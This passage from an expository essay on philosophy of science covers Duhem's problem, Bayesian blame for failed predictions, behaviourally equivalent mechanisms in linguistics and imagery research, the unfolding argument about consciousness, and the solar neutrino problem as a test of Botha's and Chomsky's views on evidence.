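| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of the failure | Product |
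| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.23. The possibilities in which H is true account for 0.18 of this, so the new probability of H is 0.18 / 0.23, or about 0.78. The new probability of A is 0.03 / 0.23, or about 0.13. The scientist should still believe H but now doubt A.

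*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) applies this method to a case from astronomy. Observers had found that the Moon was gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, which astronomers considered a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and blamed the assumption that nothing, such as tidal friction, was noticeably changing the Earth's rotation. If the Earth's rotation is slowing, the days grow longer, and the Moon appears to speed up when its motion is timed in days.

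Dorling guessed that an astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the Earth's rotation 0.6. He also estimated that, of the probability left to rival theories, only about 2 per cent went to those that would produce such an effect. With these figures, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the assumption falls to 0.003. The astronomers were not dogmatic in keeping Newton's theory, because nearly all its rivals also failed to account for the effect.

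Dorling showed that a failed prediction can lower the probability of the initially more probable hypothesis the most. If Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the assumption falls to 0.07. How well the alternatives to each hypothesis would explain the failure matters more than the starting probabilities. In the table below, H always starts at 0.9 and A at 0.6, and "unlikely" means one fiftieth as likely as in the other cases.

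| When the failure would be likely or unlikely | H afterwards | A afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely unless both are true | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Unlikely if only H is false (the Moon) | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Unlikely if only A is false | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Unlikely unless H is true and A is false | 0.99 | 0.003 |

Dorling gives Marx's theory as an example of one that deserves the blame for a failed prediction. It predicted that workers' living standards would decline in the long run under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would have led people to expect, and Marx's followers had no probable excuse. The third row has roughly this form. In the last row, the failed prediction makes H *more* probable, because the only good explanation of what happened is that H is true and A is false.

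Sober (2004) describes a milder holism, in which evidence can affect individual claims in a group but must affect them all in the same way. The calculations contradict this too, since the failure affects H and A to different degrees and sometimes in opposite directions.

Dorling's calculations do not remove the need for judgement. His figures are guesses about what nineteenth-century astronomers would have bet, and two scientists who start with different figures may blame different hypotheses without either making a mistake. He reported that his main conclusion holds for a wide range of starting figures, so the choice matters less in this case. But the estimates of how likely the failure would be under each possibility come from everything else the scientist knows, so Quine could say that the rest of science is still involved. The method makes Duhem's "good sense" more explicit and lets people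 see where they disagree.

### Testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately

Scientists can also look for evidence about A that does not depend on H, though in the case of solar neutrinos this took decades. Davis's detector registered only about a third of the neutrinos that Bahcall's theory of the Sun predicted. The prediction assumed that neutrinos remain the same type on their way to Earth, and the detector could register only that type. In 2001 and 2002 physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, whose detector was sensitive to all three types, found that the total agreed with the theory. The error was in the assumption that neutrinos do not change type, not in the account of the Sun's core.

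In *Testability* (1999), Sober made independent support for auxiliary hypotheses part of what it means to test a claim. On his view, testing a claim against a specific rival requires an observation that, given some auxiliary hypotheses, is more probable if one claim is true than if the other is. It also requires reason to believe those auxiliary hypotheses without assuming that either claim or the observation is true.

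In the example of the sealed box with the lamp, someone who wants to test the powered chip against the single loop of wire must assume that the lid lets a magnetic field through. She can check this without assuming anything about what is in the box, by holding the magnetometer over a similar lid with a known current underneath. The excuse that the lid blocked the field just when the magnetometer registered nothing can't be checked independently in this way.

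Sober's approach also makes testability relative to a claim's rivals. The magnetometer can distinguish the chip from the loop but not from a different chip that produces the same field. To test Chomsky's claim about the mind against the Platonist's view with a brain recording, a linguist would need an independently supported hypothesis about how wh-clauses affect the brain's electrical activity. Chomsky had only imagined the evidence for such a hypothesis.

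Lutz (2010), in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, objects that Sober's limits on auxiliary hypotheses are so weak that almost any theory passes. Lutz would count a theory as empirically significant if it is not empirically equivalent to a tautology. If Lutz is right, Sober has not found the formal criterion that Ayer was looking for. It is still reasonable to ask anyone who relies on an auxiliary hypothesis what evidence they have for it.

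Adolf Grünbaum had argued since 1960 that such evidence can sometimes make it possible to refute a single claim. When a hypothesis H and an auxiliary hypothesis A together make a false prediction, a defender can save H only by finding another auxiliary hypothesis that, together with H, implies the actual observation. Logic guarantees only trivial ones, such as "If H is true, then we will observe what we observed."

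Grünbaum's example was the hypothesis that the geometry of a region of space is Euclidean. Suppose physicists measure the region with rods and the results do not fit Euclid's geometry. A defender of the hypothesis might blame something that distorts the rods, such as heat. But heat expands different materials by different amounts, so if rods of many materials still match one another wherever the physicists compare them, this is good evidence that nothing of the kind is distorting them. The physicists can check this without assuming any particular geometry. The defender could suppose that some force distorts all materials equally, but Grünbaum thought this would change what "length" means and so would not save the original claim.

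In a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, Quine agreed that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial. He had needed it only to argue that statements do not each have their own separate share of empirical content, which leaves his critics much less to refute. Grünbaum's example also depends on the assumption that nothing is distorting the rods. Physicists can be very confident of this but not certain, because they can compare only so many rods, so the refutation is not certain either.

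Some of the auxiliary assumptions that worried Duhem may matter less than he thought. Dethier argues in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence* that Duhem confused the assumptions needed to derive a prediction with those needed for the result to be evidence. To predict exactly what the magnetometer will read if there is a chip, one must assume how much of the field the lid blocks, and if that figure is wrong, the prediction will fail. But any reading well above the background is still evidence of a current, as long as the lid lets some of the field through.

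### How much of the asymmetry survives

Popper relied on an asymmetry between refuting and supporting a claim. The asymmetry holds for groups of claims, because a false prediction proves that at least one claim in the group is false, while a true prediction proves nothing about them. Refuting a single claim, however, depends on how far one can trust the auxiliary hypotheses. In the following table, the probability of H again starts at 0.9, and the prediction is certain to succeed if H and A are both true and has an even chance of succeeding otherwise.

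| Probability of A | H after a failure | H after a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

If the auxiliary hypotheses A were certain, one failed prediction would refute the claim H, but a successful one would still leave some doubt, because a rival to H might have produced the same result. Proving a claim therefore requires scientists to be sure not only of their auxiliary hypotheses, as refuting it does, but also that they have ruled out every rival, including those nobody has thought of. This asymmetry between refutation and proof holds despite Duhem's argument, and Duhem himself relied on it when he denied that Foucault's experiment could prove the wave theory.

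In this table, a doubtful auxiliary hypothesis weakens the evidence from a failure much more than that from a success, so failures are not always better evidence than successes. Researchers who study hidden mechanisms are often in the position of the first row. They may have a precise claim about the mechanism but only a rough idea of how it would affect their instruments. When a prediction fails, it is often sensible to test the rough idea first.

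## Whether rival mechanisms with the same behaviour can be told apart

A claim about a mechanism can meet Botha's Test Implication Condition even if a rival claim has all the same test implications. Two mechanisms are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, as the loop of wire and the powered chip do when people only flip the switches and watch the lamp.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

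Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English that count the same sentences as well formed, one modelled on Latin grammar and the other on the work of the linguist Otto Jespersen. In his example, boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and all end up sounding alike. For Quine, a rule *fits* behaviour if it describes it truly, and *guides* behaviour only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. Both grammars therefore fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

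Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers, who cannot state either one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares these speakers to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit equations she does not need to know. Chomsky claimed that one set of rules not only fits native speakers' speech but guides it, even though they cannot say what the rules are. Quine replied that "implicit guidance is a moot enough idea to demand some explicit methodology." Speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed cannot show which grammar guides them, because both grammars classify the same sentences as well formed.

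The grammars may still divide a sentence into different parts. One might divide "Pat saw Sam" into "Pat saw" and "Sam", and the other into "Pat" and "saw Sam". A linguist could ask native speakers which division is right, but Quine pointed out that linguists do not yet understand this question themselves, so they would not know what the answers meant. He thought it might be better to test which transformations or inferences speakers are disposed to accept.

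The claim that speakers favour one grammar over its equivalents matters only if some of those equivalents are manageable. One possible objection is that they would all be hopelessly complicated, so the problem of choosing between them would never arise in practice. Quine answered that linguists could then go on choosing the simplest grammar that fits, without saying anything about the mind.

The philosophers Stephen Stich, John Searle and Michael Devitt later made much the same objection. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, considers it a centuries-old misunderstanding. René Descartes proposed that people judge distance by an unconscious calculation from the separation and direction of their eyes, much as surveyors triangulate, and critics complained that this made seeing too intellectual. The comparison helps Chomsky because it shows that a calculation can be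 unconscious and still be testable. If Descartes was right, prisms that make the eyes turn further inward should make an object look nearer. But the example also shows the kind of evidence Quine was asking for, because a rival theory that people judge distance only from blur would not predict that effect.

### Botha's conditions for existence

One of Botha's two conditions on claims about what exists in the mind, the *Reality Condition*, is that they must ultimately refer to real things that researchers can uniquely identify. The condition allows idealisation. A physicist may write about a frictionless surface because real surfaces exist and she can say what she has left out. In Botha's view, Chomsky had not tied the unpronounced clause to any real thing in this way.

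The *Determinacy Condition* requires the claims to be specific enough to test. "This clause exists in the speaker's mind" is not specific enough, so Botha suggested stating the conditions under which linguists should refuse to accept that something exists. He gave four examples of such conditions, using Chomsky's remarks for several. The first two apply to the grammar of a particular language, and the last two to theories of what all human languages share.

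| Condition | A proposed mental entity does not exist unless ... |
| --- | --- |
| Physical Basis | mechanisms in the brain somehow realise it |
| Performance | people use it in speaking and understanding |
| Genetic | it corresponds to some part of the human genetic programme |
| Neurological | certain neurons have particular properties before any exposure to language |

Each condition connects the proposed entity with something else that exists. Botha based the conditions on a principle from the philosopher Dudley Shapere, who held that anything that exists can interact with other things that exist. For example, electrons can cause clicks in a detector, which sets them apart from convenient fictions, since those cannot cause anything.

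A *Nonarbitrariness Condition* requires linguists to apply the first two conditions to all their claims about the mind, or to give a principled reason for any exception. It came from Katz's complaint about a 1975 paper by Janet Fodor, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett. They required that anyone who understands a sentence recover its semantic representation, but set no such requirement for the operations a grammar uses to generate sentences. Katz suspected that they had left the operations out because the evidence was going against the idea that sentences take longer to process when they take more operations to generate.

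The four sample conditions give linguists grounds for rejecting an entity, but they do not resolve Quine's objection. If a brain produces and accepts the right sentences, a supporter of either of two equivalent grammars can say that the brain "somehow" realises it. The word "use" is just as vague, and Botha admitted that his wording was not precise enough. To choose between the grammars, linguists must also say what difference inside the speaker would correspond to the difference between them.

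### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981, the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans compared two theories of a very small language. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences such as "John is bald". One theory has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The other has 21 axioms. Ten specify whom the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and one states that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the person named. All 100 axioms of the first theory follow from these 21, so the theories agree about the meaning of every sentence.

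Evans treated the claim that a speaker tacitly knows one of these theories as a claim about causes. If she tacitly knows the list, she has 100 separate inner states, each of which explains how she understands one sentence. If she tacitly knows the theory with 21 axioms, she has 20 such states, one for each word. Each state helps explain how she understands ten sentences, and two states help explain how she understands any one sentence. As Heal (1994) describes the general requirement, there must be evidence of a separate causal element in the person for each proposition of the theory, and these elements must be connected causally in the same pattern as the propositions are connected logically.

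The two theories then predict different patterns of learning. Suppose a speaker understands the 25 sentences that combine five of the names with five of the predicates. She now hears a sixth name in two sentences, "Fay is bald" and "Fay is happy", in circumstances that make their meaning clear. If she has a state for each word, she should at once understand the three sentences that combine "Fay" with the other predicates she knows, and no others. If she has a separate state for each sentence, there is no reason she should understand any new sentence. Even if she picked up three of the remaining 73 at random, the chance that they would be these three would be 1 in 62,196.

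The theories also predict different patterns of loss. If a speaker with one state for "John" forgets the name, or loses it through brain damage, they should lose all ten sentences about John together, whereas a speaker with a list could lose one and keep the other nine. Evans thought experiments on perception could also help. Psychologists play a click during a sentence and ask listeners when they heard it. The answers can reveal whether listeners hear the sentence as divided into parts.

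Evans thought the learning experiment would make the list extremely implausible but would not refute it outright, because its defender could add assumptions to explain why those three sentences came together.

The philosopher Martin Davies described how a list could produce the same pattern of loss. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020) retells his example of a speaker who stores the 100 meanings separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which are fed by two kinds of nutrient. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker can lose all the sentences containing one name together, despite never having had a single state for that name.

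Davies proposed also looking at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose a speaker learns from one sentence that she was wrong about whom "John" refers to. If she has a single state for the name, she would correct her understanding of all ten sentences that contain it. The speaker with the grid would have no reason to correct the other nine. Davies used the same idea to distinguish the theory with 21 axioms from one with 20. The 20-axiom theory builds the rule for combining names and predicates into the axiom for each predicate, so changing the rule would take ten revisions instead of one.

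*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* asks whether someone could invent another odd arrangement that imitates the pattern of revision. Perhaps someone could, but the more closely a list imitates the other theory in learning, loss and revision, the more connections it needs between its ten entries for John, until changing any one of them changes them all. It is then hard to see how the entries are still separate.

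Philosophers also disagree about whether these states count as knowledge. According to Wright's *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project* (1986), Evans doubted that they are even beliefs, because a belief can serve many purposes. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can use the belief to avoid it, protect her family or murder a rival, while tacit knowledge of an axiom is useful only for speaking and understanding. Wright also objected that the causal structure might reflect only the syntax of the sentences and not their meaning. According to *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Davies defended Evans with a "mirror constraint", under which a theory's structure must match the causal structure of the speaker's ability. Whether a theory meets that constraint can be tested without agreeing that the states are knowledge.

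### Pictures and sentences in the head

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s about what happens when people picture something in their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* warns that "mental imagery" can mean the experience itself or a picture-like representation thought to underlie it. The dispute was about the representation, which Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn thought resembled a picture. Pylyshyn, John Anderson and Gordon Bower thought it was a set of propositions, which can be true or false, like sentences, but do not belong to any particular language.

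Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, concluded that neither side of the debate over mental imagery had won and that experiments on behaviour could not settle it. He first defended a deliberately crude version of the theory he had opposed, in which images are grids of coloured dots linked to strings of words. A memory of a chess position might consist of several overlapping images, with some squares missing, the black king in the wrong place, and a label such as "knight attacks king". Pylyshyn had objected that people recall and forget meaningful parts of a scene, whereas a damaged photograph loses an arbitrary corner. Anderson answered that a memory made of several labelled images would also lose meaningful parts.

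He thought the experiments in favour of pictures were equally inconclusive. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object. The further one object was turned relative to the other, the longer people took to answer. One would expect this if they rotated a mental picture at a steady speed, but also if they updated a list of propositions about the object's position in small steps.

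A representation predicts no behaviour until someone says what processes operate on it, so theories with different representations can predict the same behaviour if their processes also differ in the right way. Suppose an image is a grid with three rows and three columns, and one dot is filled. A quarter turn clockwise moves a dot from the top left to the top right. A propositional theorist can replace the grid with the sentence "The dot in row *r*, column *c* is filled", and replace the turn with the rule "Change (*r*, *c*) to (*c*, 4 − *r*)". The dot at (1, 1) then moves to (1, 3), as it does in the grid.

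In general, let *f* translate each state of the first theory into a state of the second. If the first theory has a process *P*, the second can have the process

P′ = f ∘ P ∘ f<sup>−1</sup>

which means translating back into the first representation, applying *P*, and translating the result forward again. With matching changes to how the theory encodes a stimulus and produces a response, the second theory will predict the same responses as the first.

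The construction requires the translation *f* to be one-to-one, so that the second representation preserves every distinction the first one makes. The mind must also be able to compute *f* and its inverse, or carry out some other process with the same result. The construction does not guarantee that reaction times will match as well as responses, since translating back and forth could make the second process slower. To match the times, the theorist must be free to decide how long each new process takes.

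Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, attacked the one-to-one translation. He accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusion, because different kinds of representation can lead to qualitatively different performance. For example, the sentence "The cat is near the tree" does not specify which side of the tree the cat is on, but a picture has to show it on one side or the other. If people store only the sentence, they should have no systematic tendency to remember the cat on the left. A propositional theorist can add "on the left" to the sentence, but the result is a different theory from the one that predicted no such tendency.

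Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that Anderson's problem was no worse than the ordinary one that more than one theory can always fit the data. He also thought that a theory which succeeds only by imitating another, process by process, explains less than the original. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes the main kind of evidence he recommended, the relative difficulty of different tasks. One person might multiply by looking up answers in a memorised table, and another by repeated addition. Both give the right answers, but the second should take longer over 9 × 7 than over 2 × 7. Repeated addition predicts this pattern without adjustment, whereas a theory that the second person uses a table and pauses before answering would need a pause of just the right length for every problem.

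Anderson granted that considerations of simplicity and efficiency might show whether people have separate codes for visual and verbal information. But he thought that nobody could establish whether a representation was pictorial or propositional "barring decisive physiological data".

Kosslyn and his colleagues went on to collect such data. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is laid out roughly as a map of the visual field. In 1995 they reported scans of people's brains while they imagined objects with their eyes closed. When people imagined larger objects, the peak of activity moved towards the part of the map that handles the edges of the visual field, as it does when people see larger objects. In 1999 the group reported that disrupting this region with magnetic pulses made people worse at comparing striped patterns, whether they saw the patterns or imagined them. This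 made it less likely that the activity was only a by-product. Martha Farah and her colleagues had reported in 1992 that a woman's mental images became narrower, but no shorter, after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, each of which contains half of the map.

These findings are difficult to explain on a purely propositional theory, but they did not end the argument. Pylyshyn replied that activity spread across a map does not show that the brain uses the map's layout when it reasons about an image. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex still report vivid imagery. In 2021 Alfredo Spagna and colleagues combined many brain-imaging studies and found that imagery consistently activated a region of the left temporal lobe, but not the early visual areas. Recordings from inside a system also need interpretation. Researchers who can record every unit of an artificial neural network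 still find that more than one explanation can fit it.

### The unfolding argument

In consciousness science, behavioural equivalence is a problem even when everyone agrees about the mechanism. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, measures how far a system's parts act on one another as a whole, a quantity it calls Φ (phi). According to the theory, a system is conscious only if its Φ is above zero. Φ can be positive in a *recurrent* network, where signals can travel in loops, but it is zero in a *feedforward* network, where signals travel in only one direction.

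Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that no experiment can support this difference. *Unfolding* any recurrent network produces a feedforward network with the same behaviour. For example, a recurrent circuit can report whether it has received an odd number of pulses by storing its last answer and changing it whenever a new pulse arrives. If the circuit only has to run for three steps, three copies in a row can do the same job. Each copy handles one step and passes its answer to the next, so no signal goes back.

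Each further step requires another copy. If we treat the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons as simple units that update a thousand times a second, an unfolded copy lasting an hour would need about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> units. Nobody will build it, but the argument requires only that it could exist. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) also mentions a second method, Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, for replacing a system that has feedback with one that does not.

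The argument then runs as follows.

1. Researchers find out what someone is experiencing from what the person says and does.
2. The recurrent network and its unfolded copy say and do the same things.
3. According to the theory, the first may be conscious and the second cannot be.
4. If researchers trust the reports of both networks, the theory is false. If they do not trust the copy's reports, they have no evidence that the theory is right about it.

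An engineer who opened the two networks could see which one had loops, so the claim about the mechanism is testable. The further claim that the loops make the difference to consciousness is untested. It resembles Chomsky's last step in the violin example, because the available evidence fits equally well with or without it.

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalised the argument. They separated experimental data into two parts. Researchers apply the theory to measurements inside the system, such as a brain scan, to *predict* a set of possible experiences. They then *infer* which experience the system actually has from its reports or other behaviour. The theory fails if the inferred experience is not in the predicted set.

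Suppose we can replace a system with another that gives the same reports but has different insides, and the theory's predictions for the two systems have no experience in common. Kleiner and Hoel call this a *substitution*. Researchers infer the same experience in both systems because the reports are the same, but that experience can't match both predictions. The theory must therefore be wrong about at least one of the systems, and researchers know this before they do any experiment. If the predictions instead depend entirely on the reports, they can never disagree with the inference, so nothing could falsify the theory. To be testable, a theory needs predictions that depend on reports enough to rule out substitutions, but not so completely that the predictions can't fail.

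This is a serious problem only for someone who trusts reports from every possible system. A defender of integrated information theory can say that reports are good evidence in people, whose brains are much alike, and poor evidence in an enormous unfolded network. She can then test whether Φ differs as predicted between people who are awake and people in dreamless sleep, and extend the theory to other systems, as scientists often do with theories they have tested in a few cases. But the difference between waking and sleep would also support any rival theory that ties consciousness to something else that changes when people fall asleep, so she would still need evidence for preferring Φ.

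Other defenders object to starting with reports at all. Hanson and Walker explain that the theory begins with axioms about what conscious experience is like and derives Φ from them. Someone who finds the axioms certain from her own experience may accept what follows about the unfolded network. But someone else could accept, for instance, that experience is unified and still doubt that Φ is the right measure of that unity in a physical system. The axioms do not provide an experiment to settle this disagreement.

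*No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) defends a different group of theories, which hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, not on how it is wired. For a broad class of these theories, Kleiner and Hoel's substitutions do not exist, because a replacement that kept the reports would also keep the predicted experience. Such theories escape the first half of the dilemma, but their defenders have to make sure the predictions could still disagree with the reports.

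In 2025 Vikas O'Reilly-Shah, Alessandro Selvitella and Aaron Schurger, one of Doerig's co-authors, pointed out that the brain's connections change as it learns. A fixed feedforward network would not change in this way, so its behaviour would eventually differ from the brain's. Hoel (2025) builds on this difference in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. He argues that a language model whose connections stay fixed after training behaves the same as some much simpler systems, such as a giant table of inputs and outputs. No theory could count these systems as conscious without becoming trivial, he says, so the model is not conscious either. He argues that a theory tying consciousness to continual learning avoids this problem for people, because a fixed substitute would not learn as they do.

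Learning rules out a substitute that copies only what a brain would do at one moment, but it may not rule out every substitute. Over a limited period, one can treat the strength of each connection as another changing state of the network and unfold that as well. The copy would then give the responses that the brain would have learned to give, even though nothing in the copy had changed. It would have to be far larger than a copy of a brain that did not learn, so the reply from learning depends on whether a theory of consciousness has to account for systems that could exist only in principle.

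## What kind of data can test a claim about a hidden mechanism

Botha's Data Condition requires data "of an appropriate type", and he and Chomsky disagreed about which types are appropriate for claims about the mind. Both argued from the search for neutrinos from the Sun's core. Physicists settled that case more than twenty years later, so we can check Botha's and Chomsky's arguments against the outcome.

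### Neutrinos from the Sun

Bahcall and Davis were testing the theory that the Sun shines because hydrogen nuclei in its core fuse into helium. The fusion that forms each helium nucleus also produces two neutrinos, particles that Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 to explain energy missing from radioactive decay. Light from the core takes millions of years to escape the Sun, but neutrinos escape in about two seconds and reach the Earth about eight minutes later. According to Davis (2003), in *Nobel Lecture*, about 100 billion of them pass through a fingernail every second.

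Nearly all neutrinos that reach a detector pass through it undetected. Davis used a tank of 378,000 litres of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid rich in chlorine. The tank was almost 1,500 metres down a gold mine in South Dakota, to shield it from cosmic rays. Rarely, a neutrino would turn a chlorine atom into a radioactive argon atom. Every two or three months, Davis and his colleagues bubbled helium through the tank to sweep out the argon, caught it in a cold charcoal trap, and counted the atoms as they decayed.

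To predict the count, Bahcall needed a model of the temperature, pressure and composition of the Sun's interior, laboratory measurements of the nuclear reactions, and the probability that a chlorine atom would capture a neutrino. The most common solar neutrinos have too little energy to affect chlorine, so most of the expected signal came from a rare side branch of the reactions, which produces boron-8.

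Physicists state the results in solar neutrino units (SNU), where one unit is 10<sup>−36</sup> captures per second for each target atom. In 1968 the predicted rate was 7.5 ± 3 SNU. Davis found no clear signal, which meant the true rate was below 3 SNU. Better electronics later let his group separate argon decays from background noise. Over 25 years they counted about 2,200 argon atoms, which gave a rate of 2.56 SNU. That is about one new argon atom every two days in a tank of that size, where the theory predicted more than one a day.

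Many physicists suspected that the experiment was at fault. Davis's colleagues put 500 argon atoms into the tank without telling him how many, and he recovered them all. Davis thought at the time that the model of the Sun was probably wrong. Theorists suggested that the Sun's core had temporarily cooled, that it rotated rapidly, or that a black hole at the centre powered the Sun. In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo proposed that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth. Most physicists considered this idea elegant but unlikely.

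Other evidence gradually made an error in Bahcall's model of the Sun a less likely explanation. Studies of the Sun's vibrations confirmed the temperatures in the model. In the 1990s two detectors that used gallium, which responds to the common low-energy neutrinos, found only about half the expected number. This shortfall was hard to explain by an error in the model, because the number of these neutrinos follows almost directly from the Sun's brightness.

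The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory used 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, in which the hydrogen nuclei contain a neutron as well as a proton. Only an electron neutrino, the type the Sun produces, can turn that neutron into a proton, but a neutrino of any type can split the nucleus. Physicists counted the two reactions separately, so they could compare the number of electron neutrinos with the total. The Sudbury results below are for boron-8 neutrinos, in millions per square centimetre per second.

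| Measurement | Predicted if neutrinos keep their type | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chlorine detector, all runs | 7.6 SNU | 2.56 SNU |
| Sudbury, electron neutrinos | 5.05 | 1.76 |
| Sudbury, all three types | 5.05 | 5.09 |

Bahcall's prediction for the total number of neutrinos had an uncertainty of nearly 20 per cent, so the close match is partly luck. But the measured total was about three times the number of electron neutrinos, and the two should have been equal if neutrinos did not change type. Eos' *Physics Nobel Winners Also Solved Solar Mystery* explains that this change implies that neutrinos have mass, which challenged the standard model of particle physics.

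### Chomsky's analogy after Sudbury

Chomsky had compared linguists with astronomers studying the Sun. He accepted that experiments on memory or the brain could bear on a grammar, but held that such evidence "has no privileged character". Its force would depend on how reliable it was and how tenable the principles for interpreting it were. He thought speakers' judgements had so far led linguists to deeper principles than experiments on processing had.

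Botha objected that the solar theory had advantages that Chomsky's theory lacked. The solar theory referred to protons, positrons and other things that physicists can recognise, and physicists can reproduce the fusion reactions on Earth. Astronomers also use the theory to work out the ages of stars and the abundance of the elements, so a mistake in it would show up in many places. Chomsky had not connected the unpronounced clause in the violin sentence with anything known about how people speak, learn or lose a language.

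Botha also found a conflict in Chomsky's position. Chomsky believed that speakers use their grammar in speaking and understanding. If that use is part of what it means for the grammar to be real, then evidence about speaking and understanding bears on its reality in a way that other evidence does not.

The neutrino case supports Chomsky's view of privileged evidence. Neutrinos came straight from the sun's core, yet for thirty years this more direct evidence misled many people, while the theory that astronomers had built largely from sunlight was right. The neutrino count was evidence against that theory only on the assumption that neutrinos keep their type, which is the kind of dependence Chomsky described. Botha thought that external evidence carries most weight when it refutes a claim, but Davis's result only appeared to refute the solar theory.

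The solar neutrino case counts against Chomsky's other suggestion, that a scientist whose theory is challenged may simply repeat the old evidence. Scientists needed new evidence to learn whether their theory of the Sun or their theory of neutrinos was wrong. They got it by measuring the Sun's vibrations and by building detectors that responded to other types of neutrinos.

The analogy also fails in a way that measuring neutrinos could not fix. Chomsky needed evidence that his theory was about minds as well as evidence that it was true, because Platonists hold that such a theory is about abstract objects. Astronomers need evidence only that the theory of fusion is true, since nobody disputes that it is about the Sun.

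### Evidence that needs a bridge

Botha used several further conditions to specify which data are appropriate. Under the *Novelty Condition*, linguists cannot test a claim about the mind with the data they originally proposed it to explain. Under the *External Evidence Condition*, the new data must also come from something other than speakers' judgements about sentences. Examples are slips of the tongue, the order in which children learn constructions, changes in a language over centuries, and the effects of brain damage.

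Evidence can meet one of the two conditions, novelty and externality, without meeting the other. A linguist who asks speakers about a thousand new sentences gets novel data that can test whether a grammar is right about English. But a Platonist would accept the same data, so they do not test whether the grammar is in anyone's mind. A description of a patient's speech after a stroke is external evidence even if a doctor published it a century ago. Botha required evidence to be both novel and external, but only externality addresses his main complaint against Chomsky.

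External evidence was a problem for linguists who followed Chomsky, because they studied an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and never forgets, hesitates or makes a mistake. Data about real people's hesitations and mistakes seem irrelevant to such a speaker. Botha called this a paradox, because the linguists' idealisation excluded the evidence that would make their claims about the mind empirical. He wanted to keep the idealisation, since a theory that tried to explain grammar, memory and attention together might explain very little.

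His solution was to require a *bridge theory*, which describes how the hidden mechanism affects some other observable domain. A magnetometer reading is evidence about whether the sealed box contains a chip only because we have a theory that electric currents produce magnetic fields. Similarly, under Botha's *Relevance Condition*, slips of the tongue are evidence about a grammar only if there is an adequate theory of how speakers use it when they talk.

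Botha found an example in David Lightfoot's work on the history of English. Words such as "can" and "must" were once verbs, but over the centuries they accumulated exceptions to the normal rules for verbs. English speakers then began to treat them as a separate category. Lightfoot explained this with a *Transparency Principle*, which limits how far a sentence's underlying structure can differ from its visible form. His bridge theory was that the next generation is liable to reorganise a grammar with too many exceptions, and that languages "practise therapy rather than prophylaxis", meaning that problems build up before they are corrected.

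This does connect a claim about the mind with historical records, which a Platonist has no reason to care about. Its weakness is that Lightfoot needed a way to determine how many exceptions are too many without looking at when the language changed. Otherwise, he could explain any language that kept its exceptions by saying it didn't have too many yet.

Under Botha's *Relative Weight Condition*, the weight of external evidence is "directly proportional" to the merit of its bridge theory. A bridge theory has more merit the more detailed, precise and well supported it is. To calculate when the condition holds, suppose a linguist gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the unpronounced clause is in the mind. If the bridge theory is correct, a certain brain pattern appears with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false. If the bridge theory is wrong, the probability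 is 0.5 either way.

| Probability that the bridge theory is correct | Claim after the pattern appears | Claim after it fails to appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Here the change in probability is exactly proportional to the linguist's confidence in the bridge theory. The size of the change also depends on the other figures. If a correct bridge theory made the pattern only slightly more likely when the claim was true, say 0.55 against 0.45, even complete confidence in the theory would raise the claim's probability only to 0.55. Good evidence needs a trustworthy bridge theory under which the claim and its rival predict different results.

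This condition brings Botha very close to Chomsky, who had also said that the force of new evidence depends on the principles used to interpret it. They still disagreed about whether linguists need such evidence. The neutrino case is a warning for both of them, because physicists were wrong about the one property of neutrinos that mattered there, even though their theory was precise and well supported.

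### Whether performance bears on grammar at all

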